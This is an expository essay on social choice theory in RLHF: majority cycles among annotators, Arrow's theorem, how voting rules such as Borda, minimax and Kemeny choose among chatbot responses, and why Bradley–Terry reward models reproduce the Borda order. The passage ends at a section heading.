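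Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model contains several consistent orderings and that each answer draws on one of them. A statistical model based on this idea often predicted new choices better than a single ordering did. But a language model with several orderings doesn't necessarily have several sets of values. OLMo 3 7B had an estimated total of almost five orderings when comparing city populations, a question with a right answer. Gemma 3 12B had an estimated total of one on three of the four tasks, so a mixture of orderings can't explain its inconsistency there. The test is good evidence against simple noise, but much weaker evidence for any particular alternative explanation.

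### Answers to different questions

A cycle can also survive any amount of careful measurement because the "voters" are measuring different things. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, show this with HELM, a suite that scores language models on several metrics at once. On formal logic questions, three metrics rank three older models as follows:

| Metric | Best | Middle | Worst |
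|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Time taken | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Length of answer | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

With one vote per metric, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4, each by two to one. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a set of exam-style questions. This rate isn't comparable with a rate for elections, because they searched several combinations of metrics and counted a subject if any combination produced a cycle. The 23 models also form 1,771 triples, each of which could be a cycle. These cycles come from combining different qualities, such as accuracy and speed, rather than from disagreement between people, so someone who needs a ranking has to decide how much each quality matters.

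If the instruction only asks which response is "better", one annotator may look for accuracy, another for brevity and a third for tact. Rankings alone can't show whether this has happened. Splitting the 45 voters into their three groups removes the cycle whether the groups held different values or merely read the instruction differently. To find out, the developer has to check the instructions, ask people for their reasons, or collect separate judgments on each quality. Zhu and colleagues collected separate rankings for typography, colour harmony and other criteria.

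Some kinds of disagreement can't produce a cycle. Suppose the responses are lined up from shortest to longest, and each annotator has a favourite length and likes responses less the further they are from it in either direction. Such rankings are called single-peaked, and with an odd number of voters their majorities always form an order. With three options, nobody ranks the middle one last. The 45-voter profile isn't single-peaked, because each response is somebody's last choice. In HELM, Gordienko and colleagues found single-peaked rankings on every subject in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics they checked.

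### How often majorities cycle

A common baseline assumes that every voter picks a ranking completely at random. With three options and many voters, the margins for A over B, B over C and C over A then behave like normally distributed variables, each pair with a correlation of −1/3. The correlation is negative because two-thirds of the voters who prefer A to B also prefer C to B. The chance that all three margins are positive is

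1/8 − (3/4π) × arcsin(1/3) ≈ 4.39%.

A cycle in the other direction is equally likely, so the total is 8.77%.

On the same assumption, the chance that there is no cycle anywhere shrinks exponentially as the number of responses grows. If 99 responses are split into 33 separate groups of three, each group has an 8.77% chance of a cycle, independently of the others. The chance that no group has one is therefore 0.9123 to the power of 33, or about 5%.

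This depends heavily on the assumption that every ranking is equally likely, which makes it less alarming for language models, even though they can produce any number of responses. If people's rankings lean even slightly towards a common order, the majorities in a large enough group will follow that order. Even when some responses form a cycle, another response can still beat all of them.

Real elections are a long way from the random baseline. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, looked for Condorcet winners in four collections of ranked ballots:

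| Collection | Contests | With a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| Australian state and mayoral elections | 328 | 100% |
| US elections, mostly for public office | 538 | 99.63% |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 98.69% |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 73.62% |

The online polls look far more prone to cycles, but ties account for an unknown part of the difference. One tied contest can leave a poll without a Condorcet winner even when there is no cycle. Ties are common in small groups, and the polls that did have a Condorcet winner averaged only 33 ballots and nine options. If opinion is evenly divided between two options, 32 voters will tie 14% of the time, and 5,000 voters, roughly the Scottish average, will tie about 1% of the time. Majorities in small groups are also more likely to differ from those in the population the voters come from, and more cycles are possible with nine options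 than with three.

The results differ somewhat when ties are excluded. *Soft Tournament Equilibrium* (2026) uses 36 sets of ballots and survey rankings chosen to have no tied contests. The core, or set of leading options, has one member in 33 of them and three members in the other three. The sample is too small and selective to give a general rate, but its rate of three in 36 is closer to that of the elections than to that of the polls.

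The two US contests without a Condorcet winner were both close, and both contained cycles. In a 2021 Minneapolis council race with about 10,000 voters, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. In a 2022 Oakland school board race, the smallest margin was 46 votes. A 15-vote margin is enough to establish a majority in an election because the people who voted are the whole electorate. If 10,000 annotators representing a larger population produced the same margin, it would not show which option that population prefers, because sampling error alone would typically shift the margin by about 100 votes.

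### Cycles in judgments of AI outputs

Zhu and colleagues ran one of the few tests for cycles on AI outputs. Two groups of five professional designers ranked images from four generators, with 80 prompts for each of nine criteria. Depending on the criterion, the majority preferences contained a cycle on 6.2% to 15.0% of prompts. Five random rankings of four images would produce a cycle 21.1% of the time. Four of the nine rates were significantly below that figure, and 80 prompts were too few to distinguish the other five from it. Samples of the same size from other data gave cycle rates of 10.7% for types of sushi, 14.6% for films and 6.0% for images in HPSv2.

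They conclude that the designers share a weak common order, with individual noise, and that the results rule out factions with opposing tastes. The second conclusion goes too far, because a low cycle rate is compatible with deep disagreement. If three designers rank the images ABCD and two rank them DCBA, the group is completely polarised, yet the majorities follow ABCD and there is no cycle. Factions raise the cycle rate only when their rankings rotate, as they do in the 45-voter profile. With five people, every cycle includes a contest decided by 3 votes to 2, so one person changing their mind could break it.

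OpenAI's *CoVal* data (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) are closer to the problem of choosing between chatbot responses. The researchers recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries and showed each up to 20 prompts on which people's values differ, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. For each prompt, participants ranked four responses and then rated statements about what a good response should do or avoid. A language model wrote the responses to reflect different points of view, so disagreement should be more common in these data than in everyday use.

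In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), participants gave one ranking for themselves and a separate "world" ranking, and could also mark responses as unacceptable. Combining the two rankings would mix answers to two different questions. The marks add information that rankings lack, because people whose rankings conflict may still all accept the same response. In 175 of the 319 cases analysed, at least one response was acceptable to every participant.

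In *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026) use CoVal to test training methods against principles from voting theory. They count 1,399 preference profiles with about 17 people each and report that 1,320 are "strongly connected". This means that if we draw an arrow from one response to another whenever at least one person prefers the first, the arrows lead from every response to every other. A profile can meet this condition without containing a majority cycle, so 1,320 is not a count of majority cycles. For example, if two people rank ABC and one ranks CBA, the profile is strongly connected, but the majority preferences still form the order ABC.

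The overall crowd ranking that Hitzig and colleagues use in a follow-up study doesn't reveal cycles either. They average each response's position across participants, which gives the same order as the Borda count, so it produces a ranking even when the majorities cycle. Anyone with the individual rankings can count the cycles directly. But with 17 people per prompt, no single three-way cycle could meet the 5% standard, so it would be useful instead to compare the total number of cycles with a suitable baseline.

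### Deleting the comparisons that do not fit

Many developers never run such a test, because they filter out inconsistent comparisons before training. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, started with 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million. People checked a small portion by hand, using search engines and running code where that helped. The team used reward models and language-model judges for the rest. One filter keeps a pair only if its label agrees with a reward model trained on the hand-checked data and with either the language-model judges or the best reward model so far.

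A filter like this removes cycles even if it isn't designed to. A reward model's choices can't form a cycle, so the pairs that agree with it can't either. Suppose a reward model ranks the three responses in the 45-voter profile in the order of their Borda scores, with B first, A second and C third. The 45 people made 135 pairwise judgments, and 67 of these conflict with that order. The filter would delete all 67, including the 29 that put A above B, and the remaining 68 would look unanimous.

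Liu and colleagues also tried reversing the labels on discarded pairs and adding them back. In the example, that would record all 45 people as preferring B to A. In their experiments, this method raised their best reward model's average score on seven tests from 85.8 to 88.6.

There are good reasons for this kind of cleaning. When Liu and colleagues added 12 million unfiltered pairs, the reward model did no better than the one they started with, whereas filtered data kept improving it. And if the question is whether a piece of code works, a cycle of labels must contain at least one mistake. But most of the tests score a model on whether it predicts the designated correct choice in each comparison, so they can't show whether the deleted labels were errors or a minority's considered view. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that not all the discarded pairs are wrong and that their annotation rules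 may miss minority preferences.

A developer could check whether a cycle reflects real preferences or mistakes by returning a sample of the deleted comparisons to the people who made them. Annotators who had made a mistake would often change their answers, while those who held a different view would mostly repeat them. The Skywork team's language models had already labelled many pairs by how objective and how controversial the choice was, and a developer could use those labels to decide which comparisons to return first. Deleting inconsistent labels is much easier to defend for a question about arithmetic than for one about whether to leave a steady job.

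## Choosing one winner when the rules disagree

If a cycle survives these checks and the developer still wants a single response, someone has to choose a voting rule. In the 45-voter profile, the Borda count picks B, while most rules based on pairwise majorities pick A. Each result is correct under its own rule. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that every rule must give up some condition that sounds reasonable.

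### Arrow's theorem

Arrow considered rules that turn the voters' rankings into one collective ranking, possibly with ties. He set four conditions:

- The rule produces a ranking for every preference profile that could arise.
- If every voter prefers X to Y, the collective ranking puts X above Y. This is the Pareto condition.
- The collective order of X and Y depends only on how each voter orders X and Y, not on where anyone places a third option. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, or independence for short.
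- No voter is a dictator, someone whose preference between any two options always becomes the collective preference.

With three or more options, no rule meets all four conditions. *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2024) points out that virtually every rule in use meets the other three, so independence is the condition that fails in practice. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) notes that a similar theorem covers rules that choose only a winner, so choosing only a winner doesn't help much.

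The Borda count violates independence in the 45-voter profile, where B leads A by 50 points to 47. Suppose every voter moves C to the bottom of their ranking and changes nothing else. The 16 people who ranked BCA now rank BAC, and the 11 who ranked CAB now rank ABC. Nobody has changed their mind about A and B, yet A now leads by 74 points to 61. Deleting C also puts A ahead, by 29 to 16.

Pairwise majority voting satisfies independence, but in this profile it produces a cycle instead of a ranking. So does any rule that satisfies independence, treats all voters alike and all options alike, and responds whenever a voter switches sides. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with two options, majority rule is the only rule that meets the equal-treatment and responsiveness conditions. Independence makes each pair in effect a two-option vote, so the rule must follow the majority on all three pairs,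 and those majorities form a cycle. Arrow's theorem is stronger than this argument because it replaces equal treatment with the weaker requirement that no voter is a dictator.

### Does the theorem rule out one model for everyone?

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) uses Arrow's theorem to argue that there is no unique voting rule for training a model democratically, and a related theorem by Amartya Sen to argue that universal alignment through RLHF is impossible.

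The claim about uniqueness is right in a modest sense. Many rules treat annotators equally, and they disagree. Mishra's own example is a cycle with the same three rankings as the 45-voter profile, held by 30%, 45% and 25% of annotators. Plurality voting picks the 45% group's favourite. Instant runoff, which eliminates the least popular option and transfers its votes, picks the 30% group's favourite. (The paper reports the two winners the wrong way round.)

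The Borda count and all the rules below treat every voter alike, so Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out equal treatment. It shows that each rule fails on some possible profile, not that every set of preferences causes trouble. Mishra's conclusion that any model trained with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect therefore goes well beyond the theorem. The theorem also applies to any group whose members rank three or more responses, so the proposed remedy of aligning models narrowly with particular groups helps only if the members of those groups disagree less.

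Sen's theorem shows that individual rights can conflict with the Pareto condition. In the theorem, two people each have the final say over one pair of options because the difference is their own business, like the colour of their walls. Mishra illustrates the conflict with three statements about a political party, that it is fascist (1), that it is not (2), and that its agenda is complicated (3). One annotator ranks them 3, 1, 2 and has the final say between 1 and 3. The other ranks them 2, 3, 1 and has the final say between 2 and 3. These rankings don't produce the inconsistency Mishra claims, because statement 2 respects both rights and no alternative is better for both annotators. For a conflict, the second annotator would have to rank them 1, 2, 3. The rights would then put 3 above 1 and 2 above 3, while both annotators preferred 1 to 2.

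Sen's theorem is correct, but it applies only if some choices between responses are one user's alone to make. In those cases, a developer can let each user decide what they see and disregard other people's wishes about it. The theorem therefore seems more like an argument for personalisation than a proof that alignment is impossible. Mishra also recommends that developers publish their voting rule in the model's documentation. This recommendation depends only on the fact that reasonable rules disagree, not on either theorem.

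There are several ways around Arrow's theorem. One is to work only with questions on which preferences can't cycle. Dasgupta and Maskin show that an extension of majority rule satisfies independence and other standard conditions on any set of rankings that excludes cycles. Their result covers the single-peaked case but not the 45-voter profile. Another way is to ask how strongly people prefer one response to another. Maskin is sceptical of this because we can check a claimed ranking by offering the person a choice, but we have no similar test for a claimed intensity. A third way is to randomise. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a proof that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule to satisfy Arrow's axioms.

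Someone who has only rankings and wants one winner every time has to weaken the independence condition. Conitzer and colleagues regard this as the general lesson of the research that followed Arrow. They propose making the choice of voting rule an explicit step in training. A jury would rank the responses, the chosen rule would combine the rankings, and the reward model would learn from the result.

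### The main rules, step by step

The Borda count elects B, with A second and C third. Black's method elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise uses the Borda count. There is no Condorcet winner here, so Black's method also elects B.

Two other rules eliminate options one at a time. Instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first places and transfers its ballots to each voter's next choice. C has 11 first places, against 18 for A and 16 for B, so it is removed first. Its ballots go to A, which then beats B by 29 to 16. Baldwin's method removes the option with the lowest Borda score, recalculates the scores and repeats. It also removes C first, and A then beats B.

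A third family of rules uses the size of the majorities. One of them, minimax, elects the option whose worst defeat is smallest. A loses to C by 9, B loses to A by 13 and C loses to B by 23, so A wins.

Ranked pairs goes through the majorities from largest to smallest and accepts each one unless it would create a cycle with those already accepted. It accepts B over C, then A over B, and skips C over A, which gives the ranking ABC.

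Schulze's method, also known as beat path, compares chains of victories, where a chain's strength is its smallest margin. A beats B directly by 13. The only chain from B back to A runs through C, with margins of 23 and 9, so its strength is 9. A also has a chain to C through B with a strength of 13, while C beats A directly by only 9. A therefore ranks ahead of both B and C.

Kemeny's rule looks for the ranking that agrees with the most individual judgments. The six possible rankings match the voters' 135 pairwise judgments as follows:

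| Ranking | Judgments that agree |
|---|---|
| ABC | 81 |
| BCA | 77 |
| BAC | 68 |
| CAB | 67 |
| ACB | 58 |
| CBA | 54 |

ABC agrees with the most judgments, so A wins.

Copeland's method counts the majority contests each option wins and ignores the margins. Every option wins one and loses one, so all three tie. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent alignment projects replace the annotators' votes on each pair with a single majority label before fitting the reward model, which amounts to Copeland's rule. In a profile like this one, that step discards the margins that every other majority-based rule here uses to separate the options.

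The number of rules that choose A overstates the support for it. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (Brandt, Dong and Peters, 2024) shows that minimax, ranked pairs, Schulze and Kemeny always give the same winner or winners when there are three options. In that case, all four follow Condorcet's own instruction to drop the weakest majority in the cycle. His instruction is vague only for four or more candidates.

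With four options, these rules can pick different winners. Suppose nine people divide equally between the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, and then four of them rank a new option D first while five rank it last. D loses to every other option by 5 to 4, but A, B and C each lose to one of the others by 6 to 3. Minimax elects D because its worst loss is the smallest. The other three rules never elect an option that loses to every other.

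The Borda count, instant runoff and ranked pairs can each elect a different winner. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters: 4 rank ABC, 4 ACB, 9 BCA, 4 CAB and 2 CBA. The Borda count elects C, instant runoff elects A and ranked pairs elects B. If A, B and C were model responses, a developer could defend choosing any of them by citing a well-known rule, which is a good reason to choose the rule before seeing the results.

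### The case for the Borda count

Some of the best arguments for the Borda count concern what happens when more people vote. Suppose a developer gets the 45 rankings from one contractor and 21 more from another, where 11 people rank ACB and 10 rank CBA. Ranked pairs picks A from the first batch and also from the second, where a majority rank A first. When the developer pools the batches, A beats B by 40 to 26, C beats A by 37 to 29, and B beats C by only 34 to 32. Ranked pairs then drops B's win over C and elects C. Minimax, Schulze, Kemeny, Baldwin and instant runoff all do the same.

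Consistency, the central condition in H. Peyton Young's 1974 characterisation of the Borda count, requires that if separate groups choose the same winner, the combined group chooses it too. Rules that total points satisfy this condition because each option's total in the combined group is the sum of its totals in the separate groups. Young also proved that only rules that award points by position are consistent and treat all voters and all options equally. No rule that always elects the Condorcet winner can be consistent. Brandt and colleagues found that, with three options, every such rule violates consistency once there are eight voters, but some refinements of minimax satisfy it with up to seven.

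A supporter of majority rule can explain the switch to C by pointing out that all 21 people in the second batch prefer C to B, which nearly cancels C's one heavy defeat. But a developer might struggle to explain to two groups that each got A why their combined answer is C.

The Borda count also satisfies participation, which means that a voter never gets a worse result by voting than by abstaining. A ballot gives more points to options that the voter ranks higher. So if an extra ballot changes the winner, the new winner must have gained more points from it than the old one did, which means the voter prefers the new winner. With three options, minimax also satisfies participation if ties follow a fixed order, and Brandt and colleagues prove that, among rules that always elect the Condorcet winner, essentially only refinements of minimax can satisfy it.

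Hervé Moulin proved that, with four or more options, any rule that always elects the Condorcet winner is subject to the no-show paradox: for some set of voter rankings, a voter gets a worse result by taking part than by staying away. His proof needed 25 voters. *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (Brandt, Geist and Peters, 2016) reduced that number to 12, using software that searches for solutions to logical formulas. For four options and up to 11 voters, the software constructed a rule that always elects the Condorcet winner and avoids the paradox, so 12 is the smallest number that works. If a developer uses such a rule to combine annotators' rankings, recruiting one more annotator can therefore move the result away from what that annotator wants.

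Maskin offers a different kind of defence. Suppose that the three rankings in the 45-voter profile, ABC, BCA and CAB, are the only possible ballots. If a third of the voters cast each, two-thirds prefer A to B, but all three options must tie by Saari's symmetry argument. By independence, A and B must then tie whenever exactly two-thirds prefer A to B, so if the rule responds to votes, A needs more than two-thirds to finish above B. In the 45-voter profile only 64% prefer A to B, so B finishes above A. B also finishes above C, with 76%, and A finishes above C because only 60% prefer C to A. The order is BAC, the same as in the Borda count.

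The argument works because the Borda count satisfies even Arrow's original condition on these three ballots. Anyone who prefers B to A must have ranked BCA, with C in between, and anyone who prefers A to B must have ranked them next to each other. If voters can also rank BAC, a preference for B over A may span one place or two, and the Borda count scores the two cases differently.

Maskin thinks that an observer with no advance information distinguishing the options should expect a voter's preference for B over A to be stronger, on average, if the voter ranks another option between them. He therefore weakens independence so that the collective order of two options may also depend on how many others each voter ranks between them. The weaker condition still rules out plurality voting and instant runoff, in which a third candidate can split the vote without being ranked between the two leaders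 on any ballot. The Borda count is the only rule that satisfies this condition together with standard conditions of fairness, responsiveness, continuity and a mild form of consistency.

Maskin's proof assumes a continuum of voters, but Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend the result to finite numbers of voters by also requiring that small changes in preferences not have excessive effects. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) also gives a version for finite electorates and more than three options. With exactly three options, the weakened independence condition contributes less to singling out the Borda count. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs three-candidate rules that satisfy it and other sensible criteria but are still far from the Borda count.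 Maskin's theorem excludes such rules through its consistency requirement.

The premise about strength of preference also seems less reliable for chatbot responses than for political candidates. If a model generated the options, a response ranked between two others may just be a paraphrase of one of them, so its position is weak evidence of how strongly the annotator prefers one to the other.

Finally, the Borda count tends to favour broadly acceptable options. In the 45-voter profile, 11 people rank B last, while 16 rank A last and 18 rank C last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as a compromise that no subgroup strongly objects to, and they mention the standard criticism that the rule favours bland options over distinctive ones. That criticism would fairly apply to response B, the long survey of considerations on both sides.

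But this is only a tendency. Suppose 60% of voters rank one of three options first, 40% rank it last, and each group splits evenly on how to order the other two. The polarising option wins the Borda count, with an average of 1.2 points per voter against 0.9 for each of the others. A developer who mainly wants to avoid responses that some group finds unacceptable should ask voters directly which responses they find unacceptable.

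### The case for following majorities

If there is a Condorcet winner, choosing any other response overrules a majority who prefer the Condorcet winner. Critics may still dislike the Condorcet winner, but they can't name a response that most people would have preferred.

A Condorcet winner also stays the winner when any losing option drops out. Holliday (2026), in *The incompatibility of the Condorcet winner and loser criteria with positive involvement*, uses this to motivate the requirement that a rule elect the Condorcet winner, since otherwise the result may depend on which losing candidates happened to stay in. This matters more for language models than for elections, because political candidates choose to stand and must qualify, while the developer's sampling usually determines which responses are on the list. Under the Borda count, an accident of sampling could change the winner, as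 green did in the earlier three-colour example.

These arguments are weaker in a cycle. In the 45-voter profile, most voters prefer C to A, so A has no majority mandate, only the smallest majority against it. A beats B if C is removed, but B beats C if A is removed, and C beats A if B is removed. Anyone who calls C the irrelevant option therefore needs a reason. Some decent reasons are that C has the fewest first places, the most last places and the heaviest defeat.

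A better argument for A relies on a modest requirement called positive involvement. If an option is winning, adding a voter who ranks it first shouldn't make it lose. Suppose a rule picks B from the 45 voters, and then ten more people join who all rank BAC. Positive involvement says B should still win. But A now beats B by 29 to 26 and C by 28 to 27, so A is the Condorcet winner. A rule that always elects Condorcet winners must therefore switch to A, and B loses because ten of its supporters joined. Similarly, if the rule picks C from the original 45 and 14 people who rank CBA join, B becomes the Condorcet winner and C loses. Such a rule can therefore satisfy positive involvement here only if it picks A from the original 45.

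This counts against Black's method, which otherwise looks like an attractive compromise between the two camps. It picks B from the original 45 voters but not once the ten supporters join. The Borda count still picks B, with 70 points to A's 57, but only because it can pass over a Condorcet winner. This leaves two fairly coherent positions on the 45-voter profile. Someone who insists on Condorcet winners should choose A, and someone who accepts Maskin's or Saari's view of balanced rankings should choose B.

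Weakening independence can also lead to rules based on majorities, so it doesn't by itself determine which rule to use. Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, propose a different weakening called Coherent IIA. Together with five other axioms that known voting procedures widely satisfy, it singles out Split Cycle, a rule that discards the weakest majority in every cycle and keeps the rest. In the 45-voter profile, Split Cycle discards C's win over A and leaves A undefeated. Maskin's condition lets the result depend on strength of preference, as inferred from positions in the rankings, whereas Split Cycle uses only the majority margins.

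Majority rules have their own conflicts, which get worse as the number of options grows. Holliday considers four requirements: always elect a Condorcet winner, never elect an option that loses to every other, satisfy positive involvement, and let one extra voter break any tie. No rule meets all four in general. The Borda count fails only the first. Minimax can elect an option that loses to all the others, like D in the nine-voter example. Ranked pairs fails positive involvement, and Split Cycle can leave ties that one voter can't break. The conflict remains even if we allow any fixed number of extra voters to break ties.

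Holliday's proof uses five candidates, but with three, minimax meets all four requirements. Choosing among majority rules is therefore fairly easy when annotators rank three responses, but involves a trade-off when they rank many.

### When the vote estimates a right answer

So far the voters have wanted different things. If they are instead judging which of three proofs is soundest, the aim is to find the answer most likely to be correct. Condorcet's model assumes that there is one true ranking and that each pairwise judgment is independently correct with the same probability, above one half.

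Under this model, the most probable ranking is Kemeny's, the one that agrees with the most judgments. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, credits Condorcet with finding a statistically correct rule for ranking the options. But Young also shows that finding the most probable ranking is a different problem from finding the option most likely to be best, and that the Borda count sometimes gives a better estimate of the best option.

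The 45-voter profile illustrates the difference. If each judgment is right with probability p, and all six rankings are equally likely beforehand, then a ranking that agrees with k of the 135 judgments has a probability proportional to (p/(1 − p))^k. The probability that an option is best is proportional to the sum of these values for the two rankings that put it first. The two rankings that put A first agree with 81 and 58 judgments, and the two that put B first agree with 77 and 68.

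| Probability that a judgment is right | A is best | B is best | C is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 37% | 39% | 24% |
| 55% | 63% | 33% | 4% |
| 60% | 83% | 17% | 0.3% |

When judgments are barely better than coin tosses, the options rank by the sum of their two agreement counts. The sums are 139 for A, 145 for B and 121 for C, which gives the Borda order. As judgments become more reliable, the best-fitting ranking outweighs the others, and its top option, A, wins. The winner changes from B to A at an accuracy of about 51.4%, so here the Borda count is the better estimator only when voters are very unreliable.

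Young analysed the most likely winner when noise is very high and when it is very low. *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* notes that his analysis rests on an example and "appears to be flawed", and that Procaccia and colleagues later formalised it.

A developer should also check that the model of error fits. An accuracy of 60% matches ABC best, since 81 is 60% of 135. But if ABC were the true ranking and people judged with that accuracy, about 46% of the ballots should be ACB, BAC or CBA, and the profile contains none. This looks much more like three groups with different views than one group making mistakes, so it would be wrong to present A as the probable truth because of the 83% figure.

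The choice of rule therefore depends on what the developer wants the vote to do:

| Purpose | Suitable rule | Choice in the 45-voter profile | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a compromise with broad support | Borda | B | Can overrule a majority, and depends on which other responses are on the list |
| Respect majorities | The Condorcet winner, or minimax, ranked pairs or Schulze if there is none | A | Merging groups or adding voters can have perverse effects |
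| Estimate the correct ranking | Kemeny | ABC | Assumes that disagreement is error |
| Estimate the best answer from very unreliable judgments | Borda | B | Assumes that disagreement is error, and the evidence for any answer is weak |
| Estimate the best answer from more reliable judgments | The top of Kemeny's ranking | A | Assumes that disagreement is error |

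## What reward-model training does with conflicting comparisons

Developers who train on human comparisons usually fit a reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss, without choosing a voting rule. Under idealised conditions, this ranks the responses by their Borda scores. In the 45-voter profile it puts B first, even if the developers never considered whether A or B should rank higher.

### The result and its conditions

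Take one prompt and a list of candidate responses. The result needs three conditions:

- The developer has unlimited comparisons, and so knows what share of the population prefers any response y to any other response z. Write P(y over z) for this share.
- The reward model can give each response any score, regardless of the scores it gives the others.
- Both responses in every comparison come from the same distribution, D, so all responses face the same mix of opponents.

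In this setting, the Borda score of y is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers y to a response drawn from D, where drawing y itself counts as half a win. If A, B and C are equally likely to be drawn, the 45-voter profile gives them scores of 51.5%, 53.7% and 44.8%, which rank them in the same order as their Borda counts of 47, 50 and 38 points.

In Halpern and colleagues' version of the theorem, the rewards with the lowest average loss rank y above z exactly when y has the higher Borda score. None of the three conditions requires people's preferences to fit the Bradley–Terry model, so the theorem covers annotators who disagree in ways the model can't represent, including those whose majorities form a cycle. Real training meets the conditions only roughly, and the ranking can change when they fail.

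### The proof

Write σ(x) for the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x). The proof has three steps.

**One pair.** Let d = r(y) − r(z) be the difference between two responses' rewards. A share P of annotators prefer y and the rest prefer z, so the average loss on this pair is

−P log σ(d) − (1 − P) log(1 − σ(d)).

Now raise r(y) slightly. The slope of log σ(d) is 1 − σ(d), and the slope of log(1 − σ(d)) is −σ(d). The loss therefore changes at the rate

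−P(1 − σ(d)) + (1 − P)σ(d) = σ(d) − P.

This is the share the reward model predicts will prefer y, minus the share that actually prefers y. If the model predicts too few wins for y, raising y's reward lowers the loss.

**All the opponents.** At the minimum, no small change to r(y) can lower the total loss, so the slopes for y's contests must add up to zero once each opponent is weighted by how often it appears. That means

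average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over z = average of P(y over z) over z.

The right-hand side is y's Borda score, and the left-hand side is the expected share of contests y wins under the reward model. Training therefore matches each response's expected wins to its actual wins in total, but not necessarily in any single contest.

**The order.** Let f(t) be the share of contests that a response with reward t would be expected to win:

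f(t) = average of σ(t − r(z)) over z.

Every response faces the same opponents, so the same function f applies to all of them, and the previous step becomes Borda(y) = f(r(y)). Each term in the average rises as t rises, so f(t) does too. One response therefore has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher reward.

The loss is a convex function of the rewards, so any point where all the slopes are zero is a minimum. But a minimum may not exist. If everyone prefers y to every other response, the loss keeps falling as y's reward rises. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) keep the rewards finite by adding a small penalty on the square of each reward. When all pairs are equally likely to be compared, the penalty preserves the Borda order, because the term it adds to the slope also rises with the reward.

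### From tournaments to chatbots

According to Halpern and colleagues, the middle step first appears in a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on calculating tournament results. There it means that the players' estimated strengths should make each player's expected number of wins equal their actual number. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry found the same identity independently in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957. If everyone plays everyone else equally often, ranking players by estimated strength gives the same order as ranking them by wins. The estimates become useful when some players have had harder opponents than others.

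Ford also showed, as Holliday and colleagues restate the result, that a table of wins and losses has finite best-fitting strengths, unique up to a common multiple, whenever the profile is strongly connected. Most of the CoVal profiles are. These early papers assumed that the Bradley–Terry model was true and that only the strengths had to be estimated, but Ford's result holds for any strongly connected table, however badly the model fits it.

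In 2009, Anderson, Dandurova, Falk and Yeganova made the link with voting explicit by proving that Zermelo's method and the Borda count give the same order when every voter ranks every candidate. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the result to RLHF in 2023 and worked out what it means for reward models. The proof is short enough to check by hand, but how closely real training matches the theorem's conditions is open to argument.

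### Fitting the 45-voter profile

With three responses and 45 votes on each pair, the proof gives one equation for each response. For A it is

45 × [σ(r(A) − r(B)) + σ(r(A) − r(C))] = 47.

The right-hand sides of the equations for B and C are 50 and 38. Since only differences between rewards matter, we can choose rewards that add up to zero.

When x is small, σ(x) is close to 1/2 + x/4. Substituting this into A's equation gives 45 × (1 + 3r(A)/4) = 47, so r(A) is about 0.059. The same approximation gives 0.148 for B and −0.207 for C. Solving the equations without the approximation gives 0.060, 0.149 and −0.209.

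The reward model's predictions then follow from the differences. For A against B, the difference is −0.090, and σ(−0.090) is 47.8%.

| Contest | Actual votes | Predicted votes | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 29 (64%) | 21.5 (48%) | 7.5 |
| B over C | 34 (76%) | 26.5 (59%) | 7.5 |
| C over A | 27 (60%) | 19.5 (43%) | 7.5 |

The reward model predicts each response's total wins correctly, even though it predicts the wrong vote count in every pairwise contest. A's predicted 21.5 wins over B and 25.5 over C add up to its actual total of 47. Each response's errors must cancel, and with three responses this is possible only if the error is the same all the way round the cycle. An error of 7.5 votes shifts a margin by 15, which is the circular part of this profile. The reward model therefore reproduces the part of the margins that comes from scores and drops the part that comes from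 the cycle, as the Borda count does.

A developer could tell from the loss that something was wrong, but not what caused it. Predicting a 50% chance for every comparison gives an average loss of 0.693, and matching all three vote shares exactly would give 0.627. The best single set of rewards achieves only 0.685, or about 13% of the possible improvement. Careless annotators, who answer almost at random, also produce a loss close to 0.693. With careless annotators, no better predictions are available, whereas here the vote shares would predict people's choices much better than the rewards do.

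Picking the reward model with the highest accuracy, the usual test, would make A the winner, while picking the one with the lowest Bradley–Terry loss makes B the winner. The order A, B, C agrees with 60% of the individual judgments, and B, A, C agrees with only 50.4%. The winners differ because maximising accuracy amounts to Kemeny's rule, which picks A, B, C, while minimising the loss amounts to the Borda count. Accuracy and loss can therefore favour different models when preferences conflict, although teams often treat them as interchangeable signs of quality.

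### From rewards to behaviour

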